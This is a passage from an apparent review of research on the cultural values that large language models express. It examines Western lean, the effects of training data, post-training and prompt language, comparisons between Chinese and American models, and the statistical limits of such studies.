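These gaps are doubtful because they depend on doubtful benchmarks. Several benchmarks are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which under the stated method would require everyone in a country to give the same extreme answer. The item numbers also don't match their labels. The benchmark for arranged marriage uses item Q45, labeled as attitudes to divorce, but in that wave of the survey Q45 asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Q75, labeled as gender roles, asks about confidence in universities.

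The ratings don't depend on the benchmarks. They averaged 4.23 for the American baseline, 3.91 for Nigeria, 3.68 for Japan and 3.04 for India. So Japan is no longer an exception, and the advice for Indian users was almost exactly balanced. Adding the benchmarks back to the published gaps gives ratings of about 4.3 for the dilemma about a woman's career after marriage and 3.1 for the manager dilemma, so the workplace exception remains but is weaker.

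The audit therefore supports the claim that the models' advice leans individualist, mostly on family matters, but it does not support a comparison with any country's actual values. Even the claim about advice needs some caution, because the two AI judges' ratings correlated at only 0.575 and the judges knew which country each user came from. Some advice rated "individualist" may also simply be good advice. For example, one user has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and telling this person to see the therapist a doctor recommended counts as individualist because the family opposes it.

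### Is it the training data?

The usual explanation is that models learn from text written mostly by Westerners. Atari and colleagues sum it up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They note that almost half of the world's population had no internet access in 2023, and that English dominates language technology. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that their results count against it. All three Qwen models are in the self-expressive half of the map, even though they learned from a lot of Chinese text. The four Chinese models average 2.80 on that axis and the six Western ones average 3.09, a tiny difference given how widely the models are scattered. AceGPT, which had extra training on Arabic text, was not near any Arab country even when they filled in its missing answer.

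This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model trained heavily on Chinese may still have learned from a lot of English, and the prompts in this test were in English. Arabic text was added late in AceGPT's training, on top of what the model had already learned, and its position is partly invented. The results rule out the simple prediction that a model built for a region will share that region's values, but they don't show that a model trained only on Chinese or Arabic text would lean the same way.

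Liu and colleagues trained models on different mixes of opinions from American groups and found that training data can matter. The models' answers shifted with the mix, even on questions the training had not covered. They also found that a second model trained on the first model's output picks up its value preferences, even if that output contains no explicit opinion questions. Chinese developers who train on the output of American models could therefore import a Western lean without using much Western text. But nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with countries instead of American groups.

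### Is it the English prompts?

Tao and colleagues listed English prompts as a possible cause of the Western lean. Language does affect the answers. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models were more individualistic in English than in Chinese.

But the lean doesn't disappear in other languages. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with survey data. The judgments varied with the language but still matched WEIRD countries best. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* that Atari's team repeated its study with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and that the results were largely unchanged. MacAndrew gives no figures, and Spanish is a fairly weak test because it is also a Western European language.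 English prompts probably strengthen the lean in some models, but they are unlikely to be the whole cause.

### Is it post-training?

After learning from a large body of text, a model goes through post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback pushed GPT-3.5-turbo toward secular values. It can't explain the self-expression lean by itself, because GPT-3 already had that lean and, by their account, its developers had not used reinforcement learning from human feedback. (The version they tested had, however, already learned to follow instructions by other means.)

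Comparing models before and after post-training is a better test. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites work by David Rozado in which most chatbots leaned left politically, while the models they were built from were fairly neutral. The earlier models' neutrality is hard to interpret because a model that barely understands the answer format will give near-random answers, which also average out to the middle.

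*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares four such pairs of models on benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness. Scores rose after post-training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the rating scales. But the effect of post-training can differ between models. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama and Qwen more likely to put a person's preferences above cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms.

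### Or do models just give agreeable answers?

The rise in benevolence suggests another explanation, that models give whichever answer sounds good. On several of the map's questions, saying that one is happy, trusts others or tolerates differences sounds good and also counts as self-expressive. A model could therefore land near Sweden on the map simply by giving pleasant answers.

If so, the lean should shrink when the questions are less obviously about values. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tested this with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared direct questions, such as how important religion is, with dilemmas, such as whether to support replacing a company's religious holidays with elective ones. The models' answers to the direct questions were already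 in the secular, self-expressive part of the map, and their answers to the dilemmas were further in that direction.

This is evidence against mere politeness, but the size of the move means little. Dang and colleagues converted the probability of each choice into a position on the original survey scale, so a 90% chance of choosing the secular option became roughly 9 out of 10, but someone can be 90% certain to choose an option they only mildly prefer. The dilemmas also may not measure quite the same values as the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both kinds of question, their answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics.

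A tendency to give answers that sound good could itself produce a Western lean, because which answers sound good depends on the audience. In Jordan, for example, acceptance of homosexuality is not the socially approved answer. If a model gives answers that Western raters approve of or that are presented favorably in Western texts, it has a Western lean, whatever the mechanism. The available evidence suggests that training data and post-training both contribute, but it doesn't show how much each does.

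### Which parts of the claim are robust?

The direction of the lean is fairly robust. It appears with 262 variables and with ten, in models from three countries, in personal advice, and in languages other than English. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, both friendly and combative tones tended to push the models further toward self-expression. Even if the largest effect of tone they measured, the shift of 2.41 units in Mistral-7B, had been entirely toward survival values, the model would still have been at 1.25, well above the average country.

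Models' exact positions are not robust. GPT-4o was closer to Finland than to Andorra by 0.01 units, a difference that a small change in wording could easily reverse. Positions also depend on the formula. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) places models on the same two axes but gives every component of an axis equal weight, so the same answers can produce different coordinates. Distances on Tao and colleagues' map can't be compared directly with those on Nguyen and Ahmad's, because one team calculated the weights from individual answers and the other from national averages.

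The order of the models is no more reliable. Mistral moved 2.41 units when the tone changed, which is more than its distance from five of the other nine models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which come from the same developer, are 3.05 units apart. If a prompt doesn't name a country, we can expect a model to usually sound more like a Swede than a Jordanian about tolerance and personal autonomy. The evidence isn't strong enough to call a model more Finnish than Dutch, or to rank Claude, GPT and Qwen by how Western they are.

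## Do models from different countries, or prompted in different languages, express different values?

Many researchers expect Chinese models to give more collectivist answers than American ones, and expect any model to give more collectivist answers in Chinese than in English. The expected effect of language is much easier to test, because a researcher can ask one model the same question in two languages but can't rebuild that model in another country.

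### One model from each country

Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, reported a very large gap between GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They wrote 200 questions, half about individualism and half about power distance, and asked each model every question once. In one question, an engineer must choose between a project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to put her project first, and ERNIE Bot advised her to help the team. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and ERNIE Bot scored −0.89.

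The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and the sample size of 100 answers per dimension is defensible because each answer is to a different question. But it is unclear which Chinese model the study tested. The abstract and results name ERNIE Bot, whereas the methods section mentions ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen only as examples of the kind of model selected.

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a much narrower difference. DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 read 40 short descriptions of people, from a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and rated how similar each person was to them. Segerer predicted that DeepSeek, the Chinese model, would give higher ratings than the American models to concern for others, and lower ratings to power and achievement. Only the second prediction held. DeepSeek's odds of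 giving a higher rating to a description about power or achievement were about an eighth of what its other ratings would predict. The 95% interval for this ratio is very wide, from 0.5% to 91%.

DeepSeek's explanations suggest that the difference has little to do with collectivism. Asked about a person who wants to impress others, it replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini also denied any personal desire to impress people, but it answered "a little like me", reasoning that its developers evaluate its performance. The two models described themselves similarly but gave different ratings. ChatGPT also gave significantly higher ratings than Gemini overall, although both are American.

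Even a solid difference between two models can't be attributed to their countries. GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot have different developers, and they probably also differ in size, release date, training data and post-training. Any of these could explain the gap. Models from a single company can also differ a lot. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires and found clearly different profiles for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*).

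Results from a single model can also mislead readers about other models from the same country. *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT consistently leaned toward the holistic thinking style that psychologists associate with East Asia. Someone who treated ChatGPT as representative of American models would have concluded that they share this East Asian style.

### How many models does a claim about countries need?

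The permutation test used for specification curves shuffles the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the models. It also shows how little can be established from a few models. The real labeling is always one of the possible ones, so the number of models sets a minimum for the p-value. A one-sided test counts only gaps in the predicted direction, while a two-sided test also counts gaps in the opposite direction. When the groups are equal in size, the two-sided test therefore always counts the labeling with every label swapped.

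| Models per country | Possible labelings | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With two models per country, no result can reach the 5% threshold, however many questions the models answer. With four per country, a two-sided result can reach it only if every Chinese model scores above every American one, or the reverse. If the two groups' scores overlap at all, at least four of the 70 ways to assign the country labels produce a gap as large as the real one, so the p-value is at least 0.057.

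These minimums assume that the models are independent, but researchers often include several from one developer. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five American models with five Chinese ones, but three of the American models come from OpenAI and three of the Chinese ones are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each country has only three developers, so if the developer is the unit, there are 20 ways to assign the country labels instead of 252, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10.

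Shao and colleagues found complete separation in how often models failed to give a usable answer after up to five attempts. The three Chinese models had the highest rates: 37.81% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 21.03% for Doubao-Seed-1.8 and 20.26% for Kimi-K2. The highest rate among the six American models was 16.84%. There are 84 ways to choose three of nine models, so the p-value for this split is 1/84, or 0.012. If each developer counts once, the p-value is 0.10, because the American models come from only three companies.

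The answers that the models did give don't divide as clearly by country. Some Chinese models had profiles closer to those of American models than to each other's. Kimi-K2 endorsed social dominance and inequality more than any other model, while Doubao rated dominance low.

A small p-value would not show that the country causes the difference, either. In the comparison by Sukiennik and colleagues, the Chinese models have a median size of 32 billion parameters and the American models about 200 billion, though some of these sizes are estimates. If size affects the answers, shuffling the country labels can't separate the effect of size from the effect of country.

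### What happens when researchers include more models?

Studies with several models per country have found much smaller differences than the one between GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested four American and four Chinese models. In one experiment, they asked the models to rate how likely situations were to improve, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main table reports no effect of origin or language, with a p-value of 0.15. According to the supplement, however, this p-value is for language alone, and the Chinese models scored 0.021 higher than the American ones (p = 0.0089). That test used 960 answers from only eight models, so its p-value is probably too small. The difference is also tiny. Adding a sentence about how people grow and change to the question raised the scores by 0.165, about eight times as much.

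*LLMs and Cultural Values*, by Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté, reports very similar patterns for all ten models it tested, regardless of origin. The models were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. Chinese and Western models also had similar average self-expression scores on the cultural map.

Sukiennik and colleagues found that both groups of models matched American values better than Chinese ones. They conclude that there is no reason to worry that Chinese models will impose misaligned values on users. Their data can't support this conclusion, because every prompt told the model to answer as an average person from a named country. A model could imitate Americans well and still give quite different answers to a user who names no country.

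Averaging can also make a small group of models look more uniform than it is. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, with two American ones. Qwen and DeepSeek gave different results, and DeepSeek's did not match Hofstede's scores for China, but the two models' average did reflect Chinese values. The study also prompted each model in its "native" language, so it can't separate the effect of origin from that of language.

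Origin may matter more for topics that governments care about. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a study in which models from different regions favored different political figures. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), DeepSeek and four Western models judged how acceptable various actions were. DeepSeek differed most from the others when the prompt was in Mandarin and the scenario involved institutions, such as one about corruption. The study attributes this to content moderation, which is consistent with such a specific pattern. But with only one Chinese model among the five, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.20, so the result can't be generalized from DeepSeek to Chinese models as a group.

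*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) handles country comparisons well. It analyzes each of its seven models (four American, three Chinese) separately and groups them by country only to describe the results. It also limits its conclusions to the models as users encounter them, because companies may add hidden instructions or filters.

The evidence does not support a general claim that Chinese models hold more collectivist values than American ones, but it can't rule out a moderate difference because none of these studies covers enough independent developers. Claims about particular models' behavior, such as DeepSeek's answers on Chinese politics, are much easier to support.

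### One model, two languages

In the best-known study of prompt language, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Lu, Song and Zhang gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 the same psychological tests in English and Chinese. In one test, the model picked a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with someone else, and more overlap meant a closer bond. According to Dolan, both models chose more overlap in Chinese. In Chinese, the models also explained people's behavior more by the situation and less by personality, and were more likely to reject a logically valid argument with an implausible conclusion, such as that cigarettes are healthy.

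The effect also appeared in practical advice. The models were far more likely to choose an advertising slogan about protecting the family when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

Lu and colleagues collected 100 answers in each language for every test and treated them as a sample of 200. These repeated answers show how a model responds to particular questions, but not how it would respond to others. Sun and Wang count only 4 to 12 items per task. Even if the answers to all the items in a four-item task moved in the same direction, a sign test, which counts only directions, would give a two-sided p-value of 0.125. Sun and Wang also list the study's temperature as zero, which would make many of the 100 answers nearly identical.

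The agreement between very different tasks is more convincing than the number of answers, because a single badly translated question could not explain results about circles, syllogisms and slogans. But this agreement comes from only two models, which would have shifted the same way half the time if each had been equally likely to shift in either direction.

Lu and colleagues described the effects as medium to large by the standards of behavioral science, but those standards may not apply here. The usual measure, Cohen's *d*, divides a difference by the standard deviation of the answers. In a study of people, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from each other. Repeated answers from one model can vary very little, so a trivial shift can produce a large *d*.

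### Crossing origin with language

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested the effects of a model's country of origin and its prompt language together. They gave American and Chinese models the same eight tasks in English and in Chinese. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 did six of the tasks, and the image generators DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0 did the two that required drawing. They concluded that neither origin nor language reliably produces the differences psychologists find between Americans and East Asians, and they call the resulting behavior "machine culture".

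Hu and colleagues followed the power calculation of Lu and colleagues, and their sample size has the same problem. They ran each task 100 times for each combination of model and language and reported 400 observations. In one condition, ERNIE gave the highest possible rating to every calm, pleasant feeling in all 100 runs, so these runs amount to one answer recorded 100 times. Hu and colleagues say that their significance tests only describe differences between outputs under these particular prompts. But each task compares one model per country, so the study cannot establish whether origin effects exist in general.

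Attribution is the only task the two studies clearly share, and their results agree in direction. The models read about an employee who was often late and rated ten possible reasons. In Chinese, they rated collective explanations slightly higher (3.05 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale) and individual ones slightly lower (4.68 against 4.74). The increase for collective explanations is significant (p < 0.001, *d* = 0.34), but it is a difference of 0.12 points on a single story. The decrease for individual explanations came from ERNIE, and GPT-4o's ratings of them did not change significantly.

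In another task, the models chose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians tend to pair things by relationship (seagull and sky), and Americans by category (seagull and dog). The prompt language had large but opposite effects on GPT-4o and ERNIE, so their average relational score was almost the same in both languages. Hu and colleagues report ERNIE's scores for each language, and GPT-4o's can be calculated from the averages.

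| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Change in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 | +1.60 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 | −1.48 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 | +0.06 |

In the study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o became more relational when prompted in Chinese, as the study's theory would predict, while ERNIE became less relational. Language had a strong effect on both models, but we couldn't predict which way a new model will shift just from knowing that a prompt is in Chinese.

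### Does the effect appear in other models?

Sun and Wang tried to replicate the results of Lu and colleagues with eight newer models and more questions per task. They found no overall effect of language in any of their four main experiments, and concluded that the original results were fragile. They sent their criticism to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which declined it.

Sun and Wang's replication is weaker than it sounds. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, and some seem to measure something else. To replace the collectivism scales, for example, they asked how likely a relationship is to improve, which isn't obviously about collectivism. In the attribution task, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both English and Chinese. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers closely resemble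 Chinese ones, so this could have removed the effect Sun and Wang were looking for.

The averages again hide effects in individual models. In the attribution task, Qwen's ratings on a seven-point scale were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while GPT's and ERNIE's were each 0.18 points lower. All three differences were significant.

A general claim about language needs fewer models than one about countries, because each model can be compared with itself across languages. If six independent models all shift in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.03. In the study by Shao and colleagues, all nine models left more questions unanswered in English than in Chinese (p = 0.004 by the same test), but no comparable result exists for collectivism.

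Didenko and colleagues found in 2025 that changing the language shifted one model's answers more than models differed from each other. But a model's answers can still be recognizable in another language. Shao and colleagues trained software to identify the nine models from their answers in one language, then tested it on their answers in the other. It identified the right model up to 78% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

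Whether language affects models' answers more than a trivial change, such as reordering the answer options, depends on the measure. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) found that answers correlated less between English and Chinese than between different option orders, which suggests that language matters more. Two other measures in the study showed no significant difference between the two effects.

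### Is language a weaker way of naming a country?

If a prompt in Chinese works by making a model answer like a Chinese person, naming China should have a similar effect. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tests this with 332,640 responses, using four wordings of each question. That is twelve responses for each combination of model, question, language and wording, which would fit one for each of eleven named cultures and one with no culture named. Both the language and a named culture changed the answers, but naming the culture brought them closer to those of the country's people than changing the language did. Naming the culture in the matching language worked no better than naming it in English.

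Image generators show a similar pattern. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) scores the values expressed in pictures from six systems. Replacing an American cue in an English prompt with a Chinese one raised the average score for power distance by 0.31, while switching the prompt's language from English to Chinese changed no dimension by more than 0.09 on average.

Language and a named country can have opposite effects. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o gave lower ratings of depression in Chinese than in English (66.70 against 68.22), but higher ratings when the people described were Chinese and lived in China than when they were native English speakers in the United States (68.63 against 66.30). If Chinese text had simply acted as a cue for China, both changes should have moved the rating in the same direction.

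### Translation, comprehension and missing answers

A difference between languages may come from the translation. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compares how seven models rate humans and AI on qualities such as creativity. Two differences between the human and AI ratings appeared only in English, and they were for the two qualities whose meaning had shifted in Chinese, productivity and emotional perceptiveness. The Chinese term for "productive" stresses efficiency, and the one for "emotionally perceptive" stresses consideration for others. But a smaller difference between the languages remained for intrinsic worth, even though its wording was equivalent.

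Better translations don't eliminate the differences between languages. First-language speakers corrected the translations for *LLMs and Cultural Values*, and the answers still varied by language. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) used the questions exactly as interviewers had asked them in each country. GPT-4o-mini's moral judgments still differed substantially between languages, and related languages did not reliably produce similar judgments. But official translations can also differ in meaning, so translation may still be a partial cause.

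Models may also understand some languages better than others. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) reports more significant differences between languages in models' comprehension than in people's. None of the models tested performed best in English. A model that misreads some questions will give more erratic answers, which could be mistaken for different values.

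Missing answers can also change which questions a score is based on. In Shao and colleagues' study, Kimi-K2 left 34.06% of questions unanswered in English but only 6.45% in Chinese. They calculated each score from the remaining answers, so Kimi-K2's English and Chinese scores for the same trait may be based on different questions.

Missing answers could affect results that look cultural. The nine models tended to score higher in Chinese on loyalty, authority and purity, and lower on fairness, which fits the common picture of a more collectivist culture. But 26.67% of the answers about loyalty and 21.67% about purity were missing. Some of these may not be refusals, because the researchers limited replies to 32 tokens (short pieces of text), which could have cut off a model that began with an explanation. Comparing only the questions each model answered in both languages would show how much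 of the shift remains.

There is fairly strong evidence that the language of a prompt changes some answers, since the effect appears in many models and persists when the prompts are carefully translated. The stronger claim, that prompting in Chinese makes models more collectivist or more holistic, holds for the two models Lu and colleagues tested, on the questions they used, but not reliably for other models. Someone who wants advice suited to China would probably do better to mention China than to switch to Chinese.

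## Can models reproduce the differences between countries and between demographic groups?

Naming a country usually brings a model's answers closer to that country's than switching languages does, but the answers may still misrepresent how countries differ. A model can get the size of the differences wrong, or their pattern, meaning which countries score higher and which score lower. Suppose three countries score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a question. If a model estimates 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the pattern is right, with a correlation of 1, but the differences are a sixth of their real size. If it estimates 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 instead, the differences are the right size but the ranking is backwards.

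### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, measured both kinds of error. Their human data come from a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated scenarios such as arguing at a party from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviors with 10 situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating people from a named society would give, five times for each society and scenario.

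In the table, relative spread is the standard deviation of the model's estimates divided by that of the survey averages, so a value of 1 means the model's estimates vary as much as the survey averages do.

| Model | Relative spread across societies | Correlation across societies | Relative spread across scenarios | Correlation across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | 1.58 | .86 |
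| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | 1.42 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | 1.33 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | 1.51 | .87 |

The models are good at judging which behavior is acceptable within a society, though they exaggerate the differences between scenarios. But the differences they show between societies are less than half as large as those in the survey, and they often get wrong which societies are stricter about a particular behavior. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this. After correcting for it, the models' spread across societies is still only 0.47 to 0.54 times the survey's. The correlations are .26 to .40 after Eriksson and colleagues corrected them for both sampling error and noise in the models' answers.

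A forecaster who knows little about 90 societies should give similar estimates for all of them, so small differences are not necessarily a mistake. Squared error is smallest when the relative spread equals the correlation. GPT-5's correlation is .27, so its best relative spread would be about 0.27, but its actual relative spread is 0.49. When GPT-5's estimates for two societies differ by one point, the survey results differ by only about 0.55 points on average (0.27/0.49, a rough figure because both numbers are averages over scenarios). All four models exaggerate the particular differences they predict, even though their differences are too small overall. Increasing the spread of their estimates to match the survey's would make them less accurate.

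### What Eriksson and colleagues predicted in advance

Eriksson and colleagues preregistered the collection of GPT-5's answers in September 2025, without any hypotheses. On April 13, 2026, before querying the other three models, they preregistered predictions based on two patterns in those answers.

The first prediction was that relative spread across societies would be below 1, and it counted as confirmed only if the whole 95% interval was below 1. The second was that models would identify the pattern better for behavior that people find vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models. The effect of vulgarity is large. GPT-5's average correlation was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. This effect is based on only 15 behaviors, but it remained significant when Eriksson and colleagues accounted for the small number.

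The first prediction was easy to satisfy because GPT-5's result was already far below 1. The preregistered test therefore supports the claim that models underestimate differences between societies, but not any particular estimate of how much. The relative spread was 0.53 to 0.68 on a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios, so the "less than half" result depends partly on which societies and behaviors the researchers include. The weak correlations were not among the predictions, although they were similar in all four models.

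Eriksson and colleagues also report that, because of a software error, they had based their predictions on only 15.6% of GPT-5's answers. Using all of them lowered the relative spread from 0.58 to 0.49 and raised the correlation from .21 to .27. They also report that Gemini reasoned before every answer, although they had planned for no model to do so. Neither problem undermines the two tests, which didn't use GPT-5's answers and led to the same conclusion for the two models that ran as planned.

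### Do language, wording and scale matter?

Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the study with a direct question about how appropriate the behavior is in the named society, and again with a scale from 0 to 100. On the same scenarios, the relative spread was 0.39 to 0.46 with the original prompt, 0.46 to 0.55 with the direct question, and 0.41 to 0.47 with the new scale. They also found that their main prompt was missing a space ("ofargue at a party"), but adding it made little difference.

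Prompting in the local language had more effect. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations by .04 to .12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread. But some of the added spread didn't match the real differences between societies. For Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, using each society's own language roughly doubled Claude's relative spread, from 0.41 to 0.80. The slope relating Claude's differences to the surveyed ones barely changed (0.40 to 0.41), though it would have risen if the added differences had matched the real ones. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so the prompt language can't distinguish them, and no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic. Vicario and colleagues likewise found that a model's moral judgments varied by language without preserving the moral differences between countries.

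The human data may be a weak point, because the samples were not representative and about 70% of respondents were students. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly helped. Its correlation with the students' ratings was .30, compared with .28 for the general prompt. The samples' averages for each society also agreed reasonably well with representative surveys on three values that both measured, including belief in God, with correlations of .73 to .85. But nobody has representative data on the everyday norms themselves.

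The models were more accurate for more developed societies, but most of this apparent Western bias disappeared after Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how unusual a society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how much a country's people disagree with each other and how accurately models simulate that country, so such disagreement doesn't seem to explain the uneven accuracy either.

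When the prompt named no society, three models gave ratings of everyday norms that were closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The models' default ratings matched those of real Americans less well. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the surveyed societies by how closely they matched these defaults, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

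### A scale that turned the ranking upside down

The answer format can determine whether a model appears to reproduce differences between countries. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang (2026) had two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. When the prompt gave Qwen only a respondent's sex, age and birth year, the median correlation between its country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and adding details about politics, education or income did not reliably improve it.

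When given the full description of each respondent, Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Ten of the 11 questions use a reversed scale, where 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers. When Wang described the ends of the scale in words, the difference between questions with reversed scales and ordinary ones disappeared. A researcher who used only the first format could have reported that the model reverses the differences between European countries in attitudes to homosexuality, although the error came mostly from how the scale was presented.

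The results also depend on how researchers combine the questions. Wang calculated a correlation of 0.82 across all countries and questions together, but the median correlation for individual questions was 0.44. The combined figure is high largely because the questions use different scales. Answers to a question scored from 0 to 10 are usually higher than answers to one scored from 1 to 5, and a model can reproduce that pattern without reproducing any differences between countries.

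Even the correct rankings were not very useful. Averaging the survey results of neighboring countries, without a model, gave a median correlation of 0.55 and an error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's error was 0.180. The relative spread across countries was only 0.22 to 0.28. Larger models may do better. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports that some models preserve a meaningful part of the variation between the 27 EU countries, and that Claude did so on one measure even though its average answers were too low.

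### Are models worse stand-ins for a country than its neighbors?

Khan and colleagues judged imitation much more harshly, concluding that people in other countries are better proxies for a population than a model prompted to imitate it. They told five models to answer the 180 GlobalOpinionQA items as people from 15 countries would. They treated the answers of each country and each model as a list of 180 numbers between 0 and 1, and calculated the straight-line distances between the lists. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the models were 6.14 times as far from the countries as the countries were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimized using human answers to half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94.

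This test is unfair to the models because it compares their single answers with national averages. With a between-country spread of 0.114, two national averages typically differ by about 0.16 on a question (0.114 × √2). Individuals differ much more. If 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of people choose the four options on a question, the standard deviation of their answers is 0.30. A real person would therefore be about twice as far from the national averages as those averages are from each other. A typical Brazilian would do about as badly at representing Brazil on this test as the models did with the optimized prompt.

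Using single answers can't explain the ratio of 6.14, however. Multiplying 0.16 by 6.14 gives a distance of 0.98 from the national averages, nearly the full length of the scale, while even random answers would usually be only about 0.4 away. One broken model can't explain it either, since every model's ratio was at least 5.66. Poor imitation alone could hardly produce such a large ratio, though a mismatch between the scales used for the human and model answers could. The lower ratio is more plausible, but sampling many answers from each model and comparing their average with the country's would be fairer.

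### "I am from Jordan" and two other prompts

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares three ways of mentioning a country in a prompt: saying that the user is from the country, telling the model to answer as if it were from there, and asking how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the survey data, compared with the same model's answers in English with no country named. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away. The figures are averages over 101 questions and 13 language-country pairs.

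| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models and made no difference for Claude. A study that uses only the persona prompt may therefore underestimate the information a model has about a country. The persona prompt can't explain the poor results of Eriksson and colleagues, who asked for predictions.

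The gains are small relative to the initial distances of 0.31 to 0.37, but much of that distance is unavoidable because the study compared a single answer from each model with the whole distribution of human answers to each question. If 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of people choose the four options, even the best single answer has a distance of 0.25. GPT-5.4's distance of 0.270 after the prediction prompt may therefore be close to the minimum on some questions.

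The prompts helped most with countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose values differ a lot from the models' default answers. They helped very little with Britain, Canada and the United States, and the prediction prompt moved Qwen's answers further from all three. Religion was the easiest topic and trust in institutions the hardest. GPT-5.4 did not reproduce China's high trust and greatly overestimated India's.

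Wang found the opposite in Europe, where trust in the police, parliament and the legal system were among the items on which Qwen ranked countries best, with correlations near 0.80. This may be because Europeans trust their institutions more where those institutions have a good reputation abroad, so a model can guess the ranking from reputation, whereas outsiders' descriptions of China don't match what Chinese respondents say. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can rank countries well while its answers are still far from each country's actual answers.

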